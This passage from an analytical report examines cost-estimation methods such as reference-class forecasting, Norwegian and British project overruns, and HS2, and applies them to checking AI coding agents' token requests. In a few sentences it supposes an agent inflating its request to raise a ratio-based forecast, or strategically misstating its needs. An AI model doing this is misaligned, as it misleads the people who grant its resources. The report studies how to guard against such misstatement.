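| Share of projects over the estimate | 72% | 27% |
| Largest overrun | 70.5% | 19.6% |
| Largest underrun | 22.7% | 47.0% |

Odeck and colleagues conclude that the reviews reduced overruns but did not make the road authorities' estimates more accurate. On average, the estimates were about 13 percent too low before the reviews began and about 11 percent too high afterwards.

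Both findings can be true because an authority can reduce overruns by asking for more money, without making its estimates more accurate. Suppose five roads will cost 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130 million kroner. If the authority estimates 100 million for each, three go over budget and the average error is 14 million. If it estimates 120 million for each, only one goes over budget, but the average error is still 14 million. Most of the errors are now overestimates, which people rarely complain about, and the authority still can't tell which roads will be expensive.

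Overestimates also do harm, because money reserved for a road that does not need it could have paid for another road sooner. Odeck and colleagues make this point but concede that an overestimate may do less harm than an underestimate, because parliament would have built the road anyway, whereas an underestimate can win approval for a project that should have been rejected.

Their conclusion about accuracy is probably too pessimistic. They compare the average errors, 13 and 11 percent, but overruns and underruns cancel out in an average, and the spread of the errors also narrowed. The root-mean-square error, which reflects both the average and the spread, squares each error before averaging so that none cancel. It was about 25 percent before the reviews and 20 percent after. With 40 projects that improvement could be luck, but it suggests the estimates became somewhat more accurate.

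The other reason is that Odeck and colleagues measured overruns against the budget ceiling, which is roughly the P85. Most projects should cost less than a correct P85, so an average underrun is expected. Of the 22 reviewed projects, 6 (27 percent) exceeded the ceiling, compared with the 3 or 4 expected if the P85 were correct. The P85 estimates were therefore, if anything, slightly too low.

Actual costs were on average 3 percent below the outside reviewers' estimates and 11 percent below the authorities'. Odeck and colleagues infer that the reviewers were more accurate, but the difference is only weakly significant (p = 0.07). When costs tend to fall below estimates, a lower estimate will be closer to the average cost, but more projects will exceed it. Whether the lower estimate is better depends on whether it was meant as a best guess or a ceiling.

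It is also uncertain how much of the change the reviews caused. Average overruns on roads costing less than 100 million kroner hardly changed after 2000, which suggests something specific to large projects was responsible. But large roads below the review threshold seem to have improved too. Odeck and colleagues think the reviews raised standards for all large roads, since the agency estimates them all the same way. Another possible cause is the agency's own adoption of probabilistic estimates, which Concept dates to the mid-1990s.

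### Ranges that fit on average

*Evaluation of Probabilistic Project Cost Estimates* (2021) tested the cost estimates of 69 large Norwegian projects for accuracy and usefulness. The median (P50) estimates were fairly accurate and unbiased, and about the right share of actual costs fell within the stated ranges. But the ranges did not distinguish more uncertain projects from less uncertain ones.

An estimator could get the right overall share of projects within their P85s by adding the same percentage to every P50. Suppose half of a country's projects are roads over well-surveyed ground and half are tunnels through unknown rock, and the estimator sets every P85 at 20 percent above the P50. If 97 percent of the roads and 73 percent of the tunnels stay within that figure, then 85 percent of all projects do, and the estimates look accurate. Yet the reserve is larger than the roads need and too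 small for the tunnels.

Outside reviewers of Norwegian defense projects consistently judge the uncertainty to be greater than the project teams do, according to *External quality assurance of defence investment projects*, a study by FFI, the country's defense research institute. Widening every range may correct for overconfident teams, but it does not show which projects are risky.

An estimator for coding agents could fail in the same way. If it set the P80 at twice the P50 for every repair, it might have the right coverage over thousands of jobs, but it would still allow too much for correcting a misspelled label and too little for tracking down a crash that happens once in fifty runs. Checking coverage separately for each kind of job would reveal the problem.

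## Reference-class forecasting step by step

An estimator can give each kind of job its own cost range by looking up what similar jobs have cost. This method is called reference-class forecasting. The reference class is a set of finished jobs similar enough to the new one for their costs to predict its cost. The estimator does not have to understand how anyone will do the new job, and in one version the estimator does not use the requester's figure either.

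### The planning fallacy and the outside view

The idea comes from *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky wrote for the US Defense Department and published as an article in 1979. They coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's habit of underestimating how long a project will take, even when their own earlier projects ran late. Their examples included scientists, writers, and engineers who repaired power stations. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but they noted that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it.

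Kahneman and Tversky blamed low estimates on forecasters' habit of studying the plan and ignoring how similar plans turned out. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each problem may be unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be high. If each of a software repair's ten steps has an independent 90 percent chance of going to plan, the chance that all ten do is only 35 percent. An estimate that adds up the planned cost of every step will therefore be too low about two times in three.

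Knowing about the problem doesn't fix it. Buehler and colleagues (1994) describe people who believe their predictions are usually unrealistic but still make an optimistic one for the next task. Adding a safety margin is rarely enough either, because people stay too close to their original estimate.

The remedy is to ask how long similar projects usually take. Forecasters call this the outside view, while an estimate built from the details of the plan is the inside view. *The outside view*, an online chapter on decision-making, retells how Kahneman wrote a textbook with a group. Everyone in the group predicted a draft would take 18 to 30 months, but the book took eight years. After the group made its predictions, Kahneman asked its curriculum expert about similar teams. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert already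 knew this when giving an estimate much like everyone else's.

Flyvbjerg (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, objected that this account underrates the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get projects started. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 articles, report that other researchers doubt that either kind of bias is the main cause of overruns and put more weight on complexity and honest error. An estimator that uses only the costs of finished jobs does not have to settle this argument, because those costs include the effects of whatever went wrong.

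### The procedure and its two versions

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large public projects, turned the outside view into a routine for forecasting their costs. It has four steps:

1. Choose a class of finished projects that resemble the new one.
2. Collect their outcomes and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Decide where the new project belongs among them. Without good evidence that it is unusual, treat it as a typical member of the class.
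4. Read off the percentile that matches the risk the decision maker will accept, such as the P80 for a one-in-five chance of going over.

Flyvbjerg's "outcomes" are ratios. For each past project, the forecaster divides the actual cost by the base estimate, which is the sponsor's figure before any allowance for risk. The percentiles of these ratios give the uplift, the percentage to add to the next base estimate:

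uplift at percentile p = (percentile p of actual cost ÷ base estimate) − 1

forecast at percentile p = new base estimate × (1 + uplift at percentile p)

*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020) calculated such uplifts for the British government. Of 355 rail projects with a full business case, half overran by 19 percent or less, and 80 percent overran by 60 percent or less. A new railway with a base estimate of £100 million therefore has a P50 of £119 million and a P80 of £160 million.

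The base estimate has to be the same kind of figure as the past estimates used to calculate the uplift. If the sponsor has already added £20 million for risk, an uplift calculated from estimates without such an allowance counts the risk twice. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, who reviewed the work for the government, note in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (2021) that an uplift can also be applied to an estimate that includes risk, provided that the past ratios include it too.

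The level version ignores the requester's figure and works directly with what past tasks cost:

forecast at percentile p = percentile p of the actual costs of similar finished tasks

*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares its method of predicting agents' token use with a very simple form of reference-class forecasting. This baseline predicts that every new run will use the median number of tokens from past runs by the same model on the same set of test problems.

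Both versions use past outcomes, but only the level version gives an independent estimate. If an agent triples its request, the ratio version's forecast also triples, while the level version's stays the same. An agent that knows this can raise the ratio version's forecast by inflating its request.

The ratio version is useful where costs are too different to compare directly. Kahneman and Tversky suggested it for new products, whose costs differ widely but whose percentage overruns may be similar. A tram line and a high-speed railway can then belong to the same reference class. Companies that run coding agents seldom have this problem, since they may have metered records of thousands of repairs. For an unusual job, the estimator could produce a rough figure and apply an uplift based on its own past errors. The forecast would then not depend on the agent's request.

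### Building a class from agents' records

The harness can save a trace of every run, and these traces form the reference class. *LIMBO* (2026) describes a memory system for agents that stores four items for each finished session: the task, whether the answer was correct, the cost, and the full sequence of actions and results. An estimator needs a few items in addition to these.

| Field | Why the estimator needs it |
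|---|---|
| Task type and description | To find similar tasks |
| Size of the codebase | A larger one may require more reading |
| Model and version | Models differ greatly in token use on the same bug |
| Harness and tools | They affect how much text the model reads at each round |
| Date | To leave out records that no longer apply |
| Success or failure | To separate the cost of a repair from the cost of an attempt |
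| Budget cap and reason for stopping | To tell a finished run from an interrupted one |
| Cost | Tokens of each type, money and machine time |
| The agent's original estimate | For the ratio version only |

The example record in *ClawTrace* (2026) covers about half of this list. It describes a successful run by GPT-5.4 that cost just under seven cents, with separate counts for input, output and cached tokens. It has no field for the date, the harness version or any budget cap, but it does flag that the agent opened the same spreadsheet twice. The second reading accounted for about a quarter of the bill, so a company could also subtract such waste to get a should-cost figure.

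The estimator can match tasks only on facts known before the run starts. For example, the number of files an agent edits may predict its token use very well, but nobody knows that number when the request arrives.

The simplest way to find similar tasks is by category, such as all crash repairs by the same model in the same codebase. Anyone can check which tasks belong to the category, but every crash repair in it counts as equally relevant. The alternative is to describe each task by a list of numbers and find its nearest neighbors, the past tasks whose numbers are closest. An estimator can use the nearest 20, or use more and give the closest ones more weight.

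*JOVE* (2026), a system that assigns parts of a job to different language models, keeps a limited history of recent calls to each model and predicts the cost of a new call as a weighted average of past costs. If one past call cost 1 cent and has a weight of 0.75, and another cost 5 cents and has a weight of 0.25, the prediction is 2 cents. The same approach can give percentiles, as JOVE does for waiting times. The P80 is the smallest value for which the past calls at or below it have at least 80 percent of the total weight.

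Which past tasks count as nearest neighbors depends heavily on the features used to compare them. Two bug reports may both mention the login page even though one needs a new label and the other a new database design. LIMBO chooses which past sessions to show an agent mainly by whether they used the same operations or data structure. That is probably a better guide to cost than shared vocabulary, although LIMBO uses it for a different purpose.

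Twenty runs on one bug show how much the agent's behavior varies, but very little about other bugs. Ouyang and colleagues therefore give every task the same total weight in their tests, however many times an agent ran it.

### Twenty past repairs

Suppose an agent asks for 3 million tokens to fix a crash. The company has records of 20 earlier repairs by the same agent, each of a different bug and none with a budget cap. The invented token counts below match the P50, P80 and P95 used earlier for this request.

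| Rank | Tokens (millions) | Kind of bug | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | Display | Fixed |
| 2 | 0.3 | Display | Failed |
| 3 | 0.4 | Display | Fixed |
| 4 | 0.5 | Display | Fixed |
| 5 | 0.5 | Display | Fixed |
| 6 | 0.6 | Display | Fixed |
| 7 | 0.7 | Crash | Fixed |
| 8 | 0.8 | Display | Fixed |
| 9 | 0.9 | Display | Fixed |
| 10 | 1.0 | Display | Fixed |
| 11 | 1.1 | Crash | Fixed |
| 12 | 1.2 | Display | Fixed |
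| 13 | 1.4 | Display | Fixed |
| 14 | 1.6 | Crash | Fixed |
| 15 | 1.8 | Display | Fixed |
| 16 | 2.0 | Crash | Failed |
| 17 | 2.4 | Crash | Fixed |
| 18 | 2.9 | Crash | Failed |
| 19 | 4.0 | Crash | Failed |
| 20 | 7.5 | Crash | Failed |

To find a percentile, the estimator multiplies the percentage by the number of runs, rounds up to a whole number, and takes the run with that rank. The P50 is the 10th run, at 1 million tokens. The P80 is the 16th, at 2 million, and the P95 is the 19th, at 4 million. The request for 3 million tokens exceeds the usage of 18 of the 20 runs, which puts it at P90.

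The average is 1.59 million tokens, well above the P50, because a few runs that used many tokens pull it up. De Reyck and colleagues argue that the average is the better figure for anyone funding many projects from one budget. A company that set aside the P50 for each of these 20 repairs would have 20 million tokens, but the repairs used 31.8 million.

### Which class does the job belong to?

The request looks ordinary when compared with only the eight crashes, which have a P50 of 2 million tokens and a P80 of 4 million. Six of the eight used less than the 3 million requested, which puts the request at P75. The request is also larger than the amount used for any of the 12 display bugs, so it would look high if the company compared it with those instead.

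John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that any single case belongs to many classes, and that each may give it a different probability. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. This repair is a crash fix, a job in a particular codebase and a task that arrived on a Friday. The records can show how often each kind of job exceeds 3 million tokens, but not which kind to base the forecast on. In the twentieth century, Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. That rules out a class of one, but it doesn't settle how many cases are enough or which feature to narrow by.

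The obvious reference class can be the wrong one. The chapter on the outside view quotes a 2003 article by Dan Lovallo and Kahneman about a manager planning a chemical plant that uses a new process. Plants that make other chemicals with equally new processes might be a better guide than plants that make the same chemical, because the newness of the process may affect the outcome more than the product does.

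A statistical test can help decide whether to combine two groups, but De Reyck and colleagues recommended comparing whole distributions. They also warned that a test can miss a real difference when a group is small. Oxford Global Projects found that the median overrun was 18 percent for British roads and 16 percent for roads worldwide. Its main test, which some people read as a comparison of medians, found no significant difference between the two groups, but three other tests did. The P80 was 37 percent for British roads and 47 percent worldwide, so using the worldwide class would add £10 million to the P80 for a £100 million road.

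For agents' requests, the company can test which reference class to use by setting aside the most recent 200 runs, forecasting them with each candidate class and keeping the class that predicts best. It should do this before the next request arrives, since anyone who picks the class afterwards can make a request for 3 million tokens look either normal or excessive.

### How many runs a high percentile needs

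Narrowing the reference class leaves fewer runs to count. Oxford Global Projects considers 20 to 30 similar projects enough for useful results and fewer than 20 too few. De Reyck and colleagues replied that this claim needed better evidence. The number needed depends on the percentile being estimated, and 20 runs are far too few for a dependable P95.

In the table, the P95 is the 19th of 20 runs. If the company deletes any one of the first 19 runs, even the smallest, the same rule makes the P95 the largest of the remaining 19, and it jumps from 4 million to 7.5 million tokens. De Reyck and colleagues recommend a similar check, dropping projects at random many times to see how much the results change.

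Even without deletions, the 19th-lowest of 20 randomly sampled runs falls below the true P95 about 74 percent of the time. On average, a new run has a 19 in 21 chance, or about 90 percent, of staying within that 19th value. To reach 95 percent, an estimator has to use the largest of the 20.

The chance that all n independent runs fall below the true P95 is 0.95 to the power n. With 20 runs, there is a 36 percent chance that none is as expensive as the true P95. The company needs 59 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent, but only 14 to do the same for the P80. This is the simplest case of Wilks' formula, which one team in Cantarelli and colleagues' review used to forecast the cost of dismantling nuclear plants. That team had data from nine American plants, and the chance that the most expensive of nine reaches the true P95 is only 37 percent.

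The P80 from 20 runs is also rough. Its 90 percent confidence interval extends from the 13th run to the 19th, or from 1.4 to 4 million tokens, so the company can't tell from this table whether a request for 3 million is above or below the true P80.

### Whether failed runs count

Five of the 20 runs failed, and four of those were among the five most expensive. If the estimator leaves out the failures, the P50 falls only from 1 million tokens to 0.9 million, but the P80 falls from 2 million to 1.4 million and the P95 from 4 million to 2.4 million. The request for 3 million then exceeds every run left in the class.

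Bai and colleagues compared 100 bugs that all eight of their models failed to fix with the 230 that all eight fixed. The models generally used more tokens on the failures. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Leaving out failures would therefore make every forecast too low, by far more for Kimi-K2 than for GPT-5.

A forecast of what an attempt will cost should include failed runs, because the company pays for the tokens either way. Failed runs are a poorer guide to how many tokens a repair needs, since the agent may have wasted most of the 7.5 million tokens in the most expensive run. The estimate of "seven to ten years" for Kahneman's textbook group had the reverse problem, because it described only the teams that finished. A forecast for the group also had to include the 40 percent chance of never finishing.

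Reporting the attempts' token use and success rate separately is safer. Of the 20 attempts, 15 succeeded, and the company used 31.8 million tokens in all, or about 2.1 million per successful repair. The request for 3 million is ordinary for a crash, but no successful repair used more than 2.4 million. Only four of the successful repairs were for crashes, so this is little more than a reason to ask questions.

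### Runs that a budget cap stopped

A budget cap hides how many tokens the largest runs would have used, and a high percentile depends on those runs. If the company had capped every run in the table at 1.5 million tokens, seven of the 20 would have reached the cap, and the harness would have recorded 1.5 million for each.

| How the estimator treats the seven capped runs | P50 | P80 | P95 |
|---|---|---|---|
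| True costs, without a cap | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Counts each as costing 1.5 million | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Leaves them out | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Counts each as "more than 1.5 million" | 1.0 | more than 1.5 | more than 1.5 |

Leaving out the capped runs distorts the estimate most, because they are the expensive ones. Counting them as finished produces a P95 of 1.5 million and makes a request for 3 million look absurd. The company might then keep the cap at 1.5 million, and every new record would appear to confirm it. Only the last row is accurate, although it doesn't show how far above 1.5 million the costs go.

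Statisticians call such records censored, and they can learn more from the records when the caps differ. Suppose four of ten runs finish below 1 million tokens, three stop at a cap of 1 million, and three with higher caps finish at 1.5, 2 and 3 million. Six of the ten runs therefore needed more than 1 million. Of the three whose full usage is known, two needed more than 1.5 million and one needed more than 2 million. Applying those shares to all six gives 40 percent of the ten runs above 1.5 million and 20 percent above 2 million, so the P80 is 2 million. Counting the capped runs as finished would give a P80 of 1.5 million.

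This calculation is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. It assumes the capped runs would have continued much like the others, which is reasonable if the company sets caps at random or changes them over time. But if the company gives low caps to jobs that look easy, the three capped runs would probably have ended sooner than the others, and the P80 of 2 million is too high.

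The company could also run a small random sample of jobs with a much higher cap. Those runs would cost more, but they would show how much jobs use when the usual cap doesn't stop them.

### Shrinking toward the average

A class average ignores everything specific to the new job, while an estimate from the job's details tends to be too extreme. Kahneman and Tversky combine the two in proportion to how well such estimates have predicted outcomes before:

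combined estimate = class average + ρ × (detailed estimate − class average)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes. If ρ is 0, the details have had no predictive value, and the forecast is the class average. If ρ is 1, they have predicted outcomes perfectly, and the forecast is the detailed estimate. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books average 4,000. With a ρ of 0.6, the forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies.

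The formula is wrong in Lovallo and Kahneman's better-known article, at least as the online chapter reproduces it. In the article's example, a studio expects a film to earn $95 million, similar films average $40 million and ρ is again 0.6. The article starts from $95 million and moves 60 percent of the way to the average, which gives $62 million, while the original formula gives $73 million. The article's version is backwards because a studio whose past predictions were all perfect would ignore its new prediction and use the average.

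For agents' token use, the calculation works better with ratios than with differences, because a few jobs use many times more tokens than the rest. Suppose a second model, which has not seen the request, reads the crash report and judges that the repair looks harder than 19 out of 20 in the class. That judgment corresponds to the P95 of the 20 repairs, so the prediction is 4 million tokens. Assume a ρ of 0.4, about the highest correlation that Bai and colleagues found when models predicted their own token use. The prediction is four times the class P50 of 1 million, and 4 to the power of 0.4 is about 1.7. Multiplying the class P50 by 1.7 gives a new P50 of about 1.7 million tokens.

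Under standard assumptions, Kahneman and Tversky multiply the range's width by the square root of 1 − ρ², which is 0.92 for a ρ of 0.4, so the range barely narrows. Applying this factor to the ratios between percentiles gives a P80 of about 3.3 million tokens and a P95 of about 6.2 million. The request for 3 million was at P90 in the full class and is now below P80. Even a weak judgment about the job can change how a request looks, so that judgment should come from someone other than the requesting agent.

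Shrinking also lets the estimator combine a narrow class and a broad one instead of choosing between them. The eight crashes averaged 2.8 million tokens, and all 20 repairs averaged 1.6 million. One common rule gives the narrow class a weight of n ÷ (n + k), where n is its number of runs and k is a constant. k should be large if token use varies much more within each kind of bug than between kinds. With a k of 8, the crashes get half the weight and the estimate is 2.2 million. With 72 crashes, they would get nine-tenths of the weight. A kind of bug that the agent has never attempted gets the broad average, much as JOVE starts from a baseline cost when it has no history for a model.

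## What reference-class forecasting has achieved on real projects

Most studies of reference-class forecasting apply it to finished projects and measure how close its forecasts would have come to the actual results. Such back-tests can't show how sponsors behave once they know somebody will correct their figures. Britain offers a more realistic test, because in 2003 its Treasury made the method compulsory for projects above £40 million, and for transport projects above £5 million.

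Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, examined 107 transport projects, mostly roads, that each cost more than $100 million and were approved after 2003 and finished before 2019. Budgets for the 39 British projects were based on reference-class forecasting, while those for the 68 American projects relied on Monte Carlo simulation, the method of repeated random draws used to calculate the example aircraft's P80. For the period before 2003, Park used an average from an earlier British study.

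| | Average overrun | Finished within budget | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 British public projects before 2003 | 38% | not given | not given |
| 39 British transport projects after 2003 | 5% | 62% | 50% |
| 68 American transport projects after 2003 | 8% | 53% | 70% |

The targets differ because Britain bases its decisions on the P50 and the United States on the P70. British projects beat their target by 12 percentage points, and American ones fell short by 17. Park concludes that the method delivered what its supporters promised.

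The American shortfall is the best-supported of these results. Only 36 of the 68 projects stayed within a budget that about 48 should have met, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The British success is less certain, because with an accurate P50, at least 24 of 39 projects would still come in within budget about one time in ten.

Park also raised the British budgets to an estimated P70 to make the two countries comparable. After this adjustment, British projects cost 5 percent less than budgeted on average, while American projects cost 8 percent more. The difference is weaker for roads alone and could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

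### Why the fall from 38 to 5 percent is too large

The 38 percent comes from the *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002), which the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald wrote for the Treasury. Its 50 projects included hospitals, prisons, defense equipment and computer systems as well as roads. The standard civil engineering projects, mostly roads, overran by 44 percent, so the mixture is not the main problem. One project with a major environmental problem strongly influenced the 44 percent figure.

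A bigger problem is that the two studies measured overruns from different points. Mott MacDonald measured conventionally financed projects from an outline business case or an earlier document. Park measured from the approval of construction, after engineers had completed the design. Suppose a road has an outline estimate of £100 million, an estimate of £130 million when construction is approved, and a final cost of £137 million. Its overrun is 37 percent measured from the outline estimate and 5 percent measured from the estimate at approval. A different starting point can therefore produce almost exactly the two averages that Park compares, without any change in how costs are forecast.

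Estimates were also improving before the rule took effect. Mott MacDonald saw progress over the 20 years it studied. Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, found that English road schemes started by 2007 had a median overrun of 11.5 percent, while those started later had a median underrun of 6 percent. Chapman credits reforms that the road agency and its ministry made between 2005 and 2007. They revised their inflation assumptions, required independent reviews of larger schemes, brought contractors in earlier and set up a center of excellence for project management. Most of Park's British projects were roads from the same period, so these reforms probably explain some of those projects' good results too. Since roads take years to plan and build, the 2003 rule could also have contributed to the improvement.

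Larger budgets alone could produce much of the fall in overruns. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* lists percentages, based on Mott MacDonald's results, for sponsors to add to estimates for each type of project when they have no better evidence. If projects cost on average 38 percent more than their estimates, adding 31 percent to every estimate cuts the average overrun to about 5 percent. As with Norway's roads, this increase does not help anyone tell which projects will be expensive.

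Park's figures suggest that this remained difficult. The British projects ranged from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, compared with 27 for the American ones. Without the project that ran 176 percent over, the British standard deviation would be about 28 points, still no lower than the American figure, and the average overrun would be less than 1 percent. Park gives no standard deviation for the projects before 2003, so the study does not show whether the scatter narrowed.

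### Comparisons with other methods

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles, which mostly favor reference-class forecasting, although many are based on few projects. The other methods covered include bottom-up estimates (engineering build-ups) and earned-value management, which projects the final cost from the work done and money spent so far.

| Compared with | Projects | Result |
|---|---|---|
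| Bottom-up estimates | Public housing | Reference classes came closer to actual costs |
| Statistical models | 420 Turkish public buildings | Reference classes were better before design, the models after it |
| Monte Carlo and earned value | One construction project, then 23 more | Reference classes were better, provided the past projects were similar enough |
| Risk-based estimates | Australian roads | Risk-based estimates beat a mixture of reference classes and a fixed allowance, in a small sample |
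| Conventional estimates | Nuclear plant decommissioning | Mixed, with reference classes better at high percentiles |

The Turkish result makes sense because an outside view is most valuable when nobody knows much about the project. Once there is a detailed design, a model can use information that the class average leaves out. An AI agent's first request for a job resembles the early stage, and a request for more tokens halfway through resembles the later one. An estimator could rely heavily on past jobs at the start and give more weight to recorded progress as the work continues.

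Reference-class forecasting adds little where estimates are already good. A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no pressing reason to adopt it, because the road administration's own method, based on its past data, worked well enough. At one chemical company, reference-class forecasting worked for large groups of similar projects but not for small, varied groups.

In the least favorable case, Themsen followed a Danish public project costing several billion kroner and found that reference-class forecasting did not make its cost estimates more accurate. Themsen argues that estimates come out of dealings among people who all have a stake in the result, and that a statistical correction becomes part of those dealings. Themsen studied only one project, but observed how people used the method, which a back-test cannot show.

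Better forecasts also don't guarantee better decisions. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that reference-class forecasts would have screened out some dams that lost money but also some that were worth building, so overall economic performance would not have improved. A grantor who refuses every agent request with a high cost forecast could likewise reject expensive repairs that are worth the money.

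### High Speed 2

High Speed 2 (HS2) is a railway under construction between London and the West Midlands. The original plan extended to Manchester and Leeds, but the government cancelled what remained of those sections in 2023. Park's study covers only finished projects, so it leaves out HS2. This omission matters because HS2's expected cost has risen by more than the total cost of the study's 39 British projects, which is about $33 billion if they were of average size for the study.

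Before the government committed to building the HS2 line, the Department for Transport used reference-class forecasting to decide how much money to hold back for risk. The estimates below come from the transport secretary's statement *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament* (Alexander, 2026) and, for June 2024, from *HS2 reset* (Civil Service World, 2026).

| Estimate | £ billion | Prices |
|---|---|---|
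| Previous government's range | 35–45 | 2019 |
| HS2 Ltd, the company building the line, June 2024 | 54–66 | 2019 |
| Government, May 2026 | 70.9–82.2 | 2019 equivalent |
| The same May 2026 estimate | 87.7–102.7 | Mixed |

The mixed figure adds cash already spent to the cost of future work, which excludes future inflation. Comparing it with the earlier £35 billion to £45 billion exaggerates the growth, because the two use different prices. In 2019 prices, the bottom of the range has roughly doubled and the top has risen by 83 percent.

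Alexander attributes a third of the increase to inflation and the other two-thirds to underestimation, inefficient delivery and necessary work that the original plan left out. The National Audit Office (2026) also names changes in scope as a cause. Neither gives a separate figure for underestimation.

Budzier, who runs Oxford Global Projects, the firm that supplied the reference-class analysis, blames the starting estimate (Budzier, 2026), arguing that immature designs, long lists of exclusions and optimistic assumptions had pushed it too low before anyone added the uplift. The government then failed to protect the reserve. Costs it had excluded came back without any increase in the budget, and it left inflation out until the rate passed 11 percent in 2022.

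James Stewart, who reviewed HS2 for the government, put more of the blame on the uplift. Budzier reports that Stewart thought the chosen figures were too low, and calls this view fair but incomplete. Stewart's *Major Transport Projects Governance and Assurance Review* (2025) also found that HS2 Ltd had consistently failed to produce reliable estimates and that decision makers had prioritized the schedule over cost.

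Both explanations could be right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a base estimate of £30 billion and an uplift of 30 percent gave a budget of £39 billion. If the base should have been £45 billion, correcting it alone gives £58.5 billion. If the uplift should have been 60 percent, correcting that alone gives £48 billion. Correcting both gives £72 billion, which is within the range the government now expects.

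Budzier's firm has an obvious interest in blaming the base estimate, and its argument is incomplete. The sponsors of earlier railways squeezed their estimates too, and the uplift is based on how far those railways overran, so it should already correct for an ordinary amount of squeezing. The uplift would be too small if HS2's base estimate was squeezed harder than theirs, or if officials chose too low a percentile. Choosing a high percentile is politically difficult. Cantarelli and colleagues cite an older set of rail uplifts that adds 40 percent for an even chance of staying within budget and 68 percent for a nine-in-ten chance. They doubt that many funders would accept an increase from $1 billion to $1.68 billion after the sponsor had supposedly finished its estimate.

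Budzier also counts four official reviews that reached broadly the same diagnosis. The last, the UK government's *Review of implications for the Civil Service and wider public sector* (2026), started from the earlier inquiries and did not re-examine why the estimates failed, so it adds little independent support for that diagnosis.

HS2 shows that a budget can go through reference-class forecasting and still depend heavily on the sponsor's figure. A single failure, even one this large, does not refute the method, which estimates the probability of overruns. In the British government's own data, one rail project in five overran its base estimate by more than 60 percent.

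### Bias or honest error?

Researchers disagree sharply about why estimates are too low. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, identify behavioral bias as the root cause. For Flyvbjerg, this includes both sincere optimism and deliberate misstatement by sponsors who want approval. Peter Love, Lavagnon Ika and others put more weight on complexity, uncertainty and the limits of foresight. They point out that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic, and that members' biases may cancel out within a team.

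The dispute is partly about where to measure overruns from. Love and a co-author wanted to start from the budget at contract signing, which usually makes overruns look smaller. Flyvbjerg and colleagues start from the decision to build, because they want to know whether the people who made that decision had accurate figures. Flyvbjerg's measure is the right one for checking requests, since the grantor also has to decide before the work begins.

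One argument for bias is that honest forecasters should learn from their mistakes, yet estimates of the cost of public works stayed too low for decades. The road schemes Chapman studied weaken this argument because their estimates improved after better procedures were introduced. Chapman goes further and finds no evidence of systematic bias in the planning of English roads, partly because the median overrun for the whole period was only 2.4 percent. That conclusion seems too generous, because the ratio of benefits to costs turned out lower than forecast for 67 percent of the schemes, as one would expect if planners were optimistic or wanted approval.

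Mott MacDonald found direct evidence of deliberate misstatement in several cases, where "costs had been aimed at the figure necessary to obtain approval". But it most often blamed poorly prepared business cases, which failed to define what the project required. A vague plan can result from haste or inexperience, or suit a sponsor who would rather not know the full cost, so even a detailed review may not show why a plan was vague.

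In their review, Cantarelli and colleagues call the science "far from settled". They are well placed to judge because they have worked with researchers such as Flyvbjerg, whose co-authors in 2018 included Cantarelli, and Love and Ika. Jeffrey Pinto, who also co-wrote the review, argued with Love and Ika in 2022 that bias and error together explain low estimates better than either does alone.

The cause of past overruns matters little for describing them, but it affects whether a correction will keep working. An engineer who forgets about drainage will probably make similar mistakes next year, so last year's uplift should still fit. But a sponsor who chose a low figure to win approval can offset the uplift, once it is public, by choosing an even lower one.

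### Does the method work against deliberate misstatement?

Park records that Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about whether reference-class forecasting can correct deliberate misstatement. Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that it had little potential where political and economic motives were the main reason for bad estimates. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that it should reduce deliberate misstatement as well as optimism, because it uses what past projects cost instead of the sponsor's reasoning. His condition was that an independent agency carry out the check.

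Park agrees with Kahneman because British overruns fell even though sponsors had political reasons to understate costs. Privately financed projects, whose investors had less reason to understate them, showed no improvement, as one would expect if the method had mainly corrected misstatement. But Park had only eight such projects after 2003 and 11 before, and the overall fall is much less impressive after accounting for the different starting points.

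Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagree partly because they had different procedures in mind. Kahneman's argument fits the level version, which ignores the sponsor's estimate. Britain's transport uplifts use the ratio version, which adjusts the sponsor's estimate, so a strategic sponsor still controls the base figure. HS2's troubles are easier to understand on Flyvbjerg's view, whether or not its low base estimate was deliberate.

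Another of Flyvbjerg's doubts is that a sponsor who wants a misleading figure has no reason to adopt a method that exposes it, so he has argued for penalties and rewards alongside better forecasts. This is less of an obstacle with AI agents, because the grantor decides whether to use an estimator and can run it without the agent's cooperation. Kahneman's condition is also easier to meet when the harness has recorded the resources that thousands of similar jobs used. The British projects are not evidence of how well this arrangement would withstand a strategic requester, because their budgets started from the sponsors' own figures.

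## Computing systems that predict resource needs instead of trusting the request

Operators of shared computers also receive requests from people who know more about the work than the operators do. These requests are more like an AI agent's than a railway budget is, because they are small, frequent and usually too high, and the system records what each job used.

### How a supercomputer uses a time request

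Users of a supercomputer submit jobs to a queue, stating how many processors each job needs and the longest time it could take. A program called the scheduler starts the jobs, mostly in order of arrival, and kills any job that exceeds its stated time.

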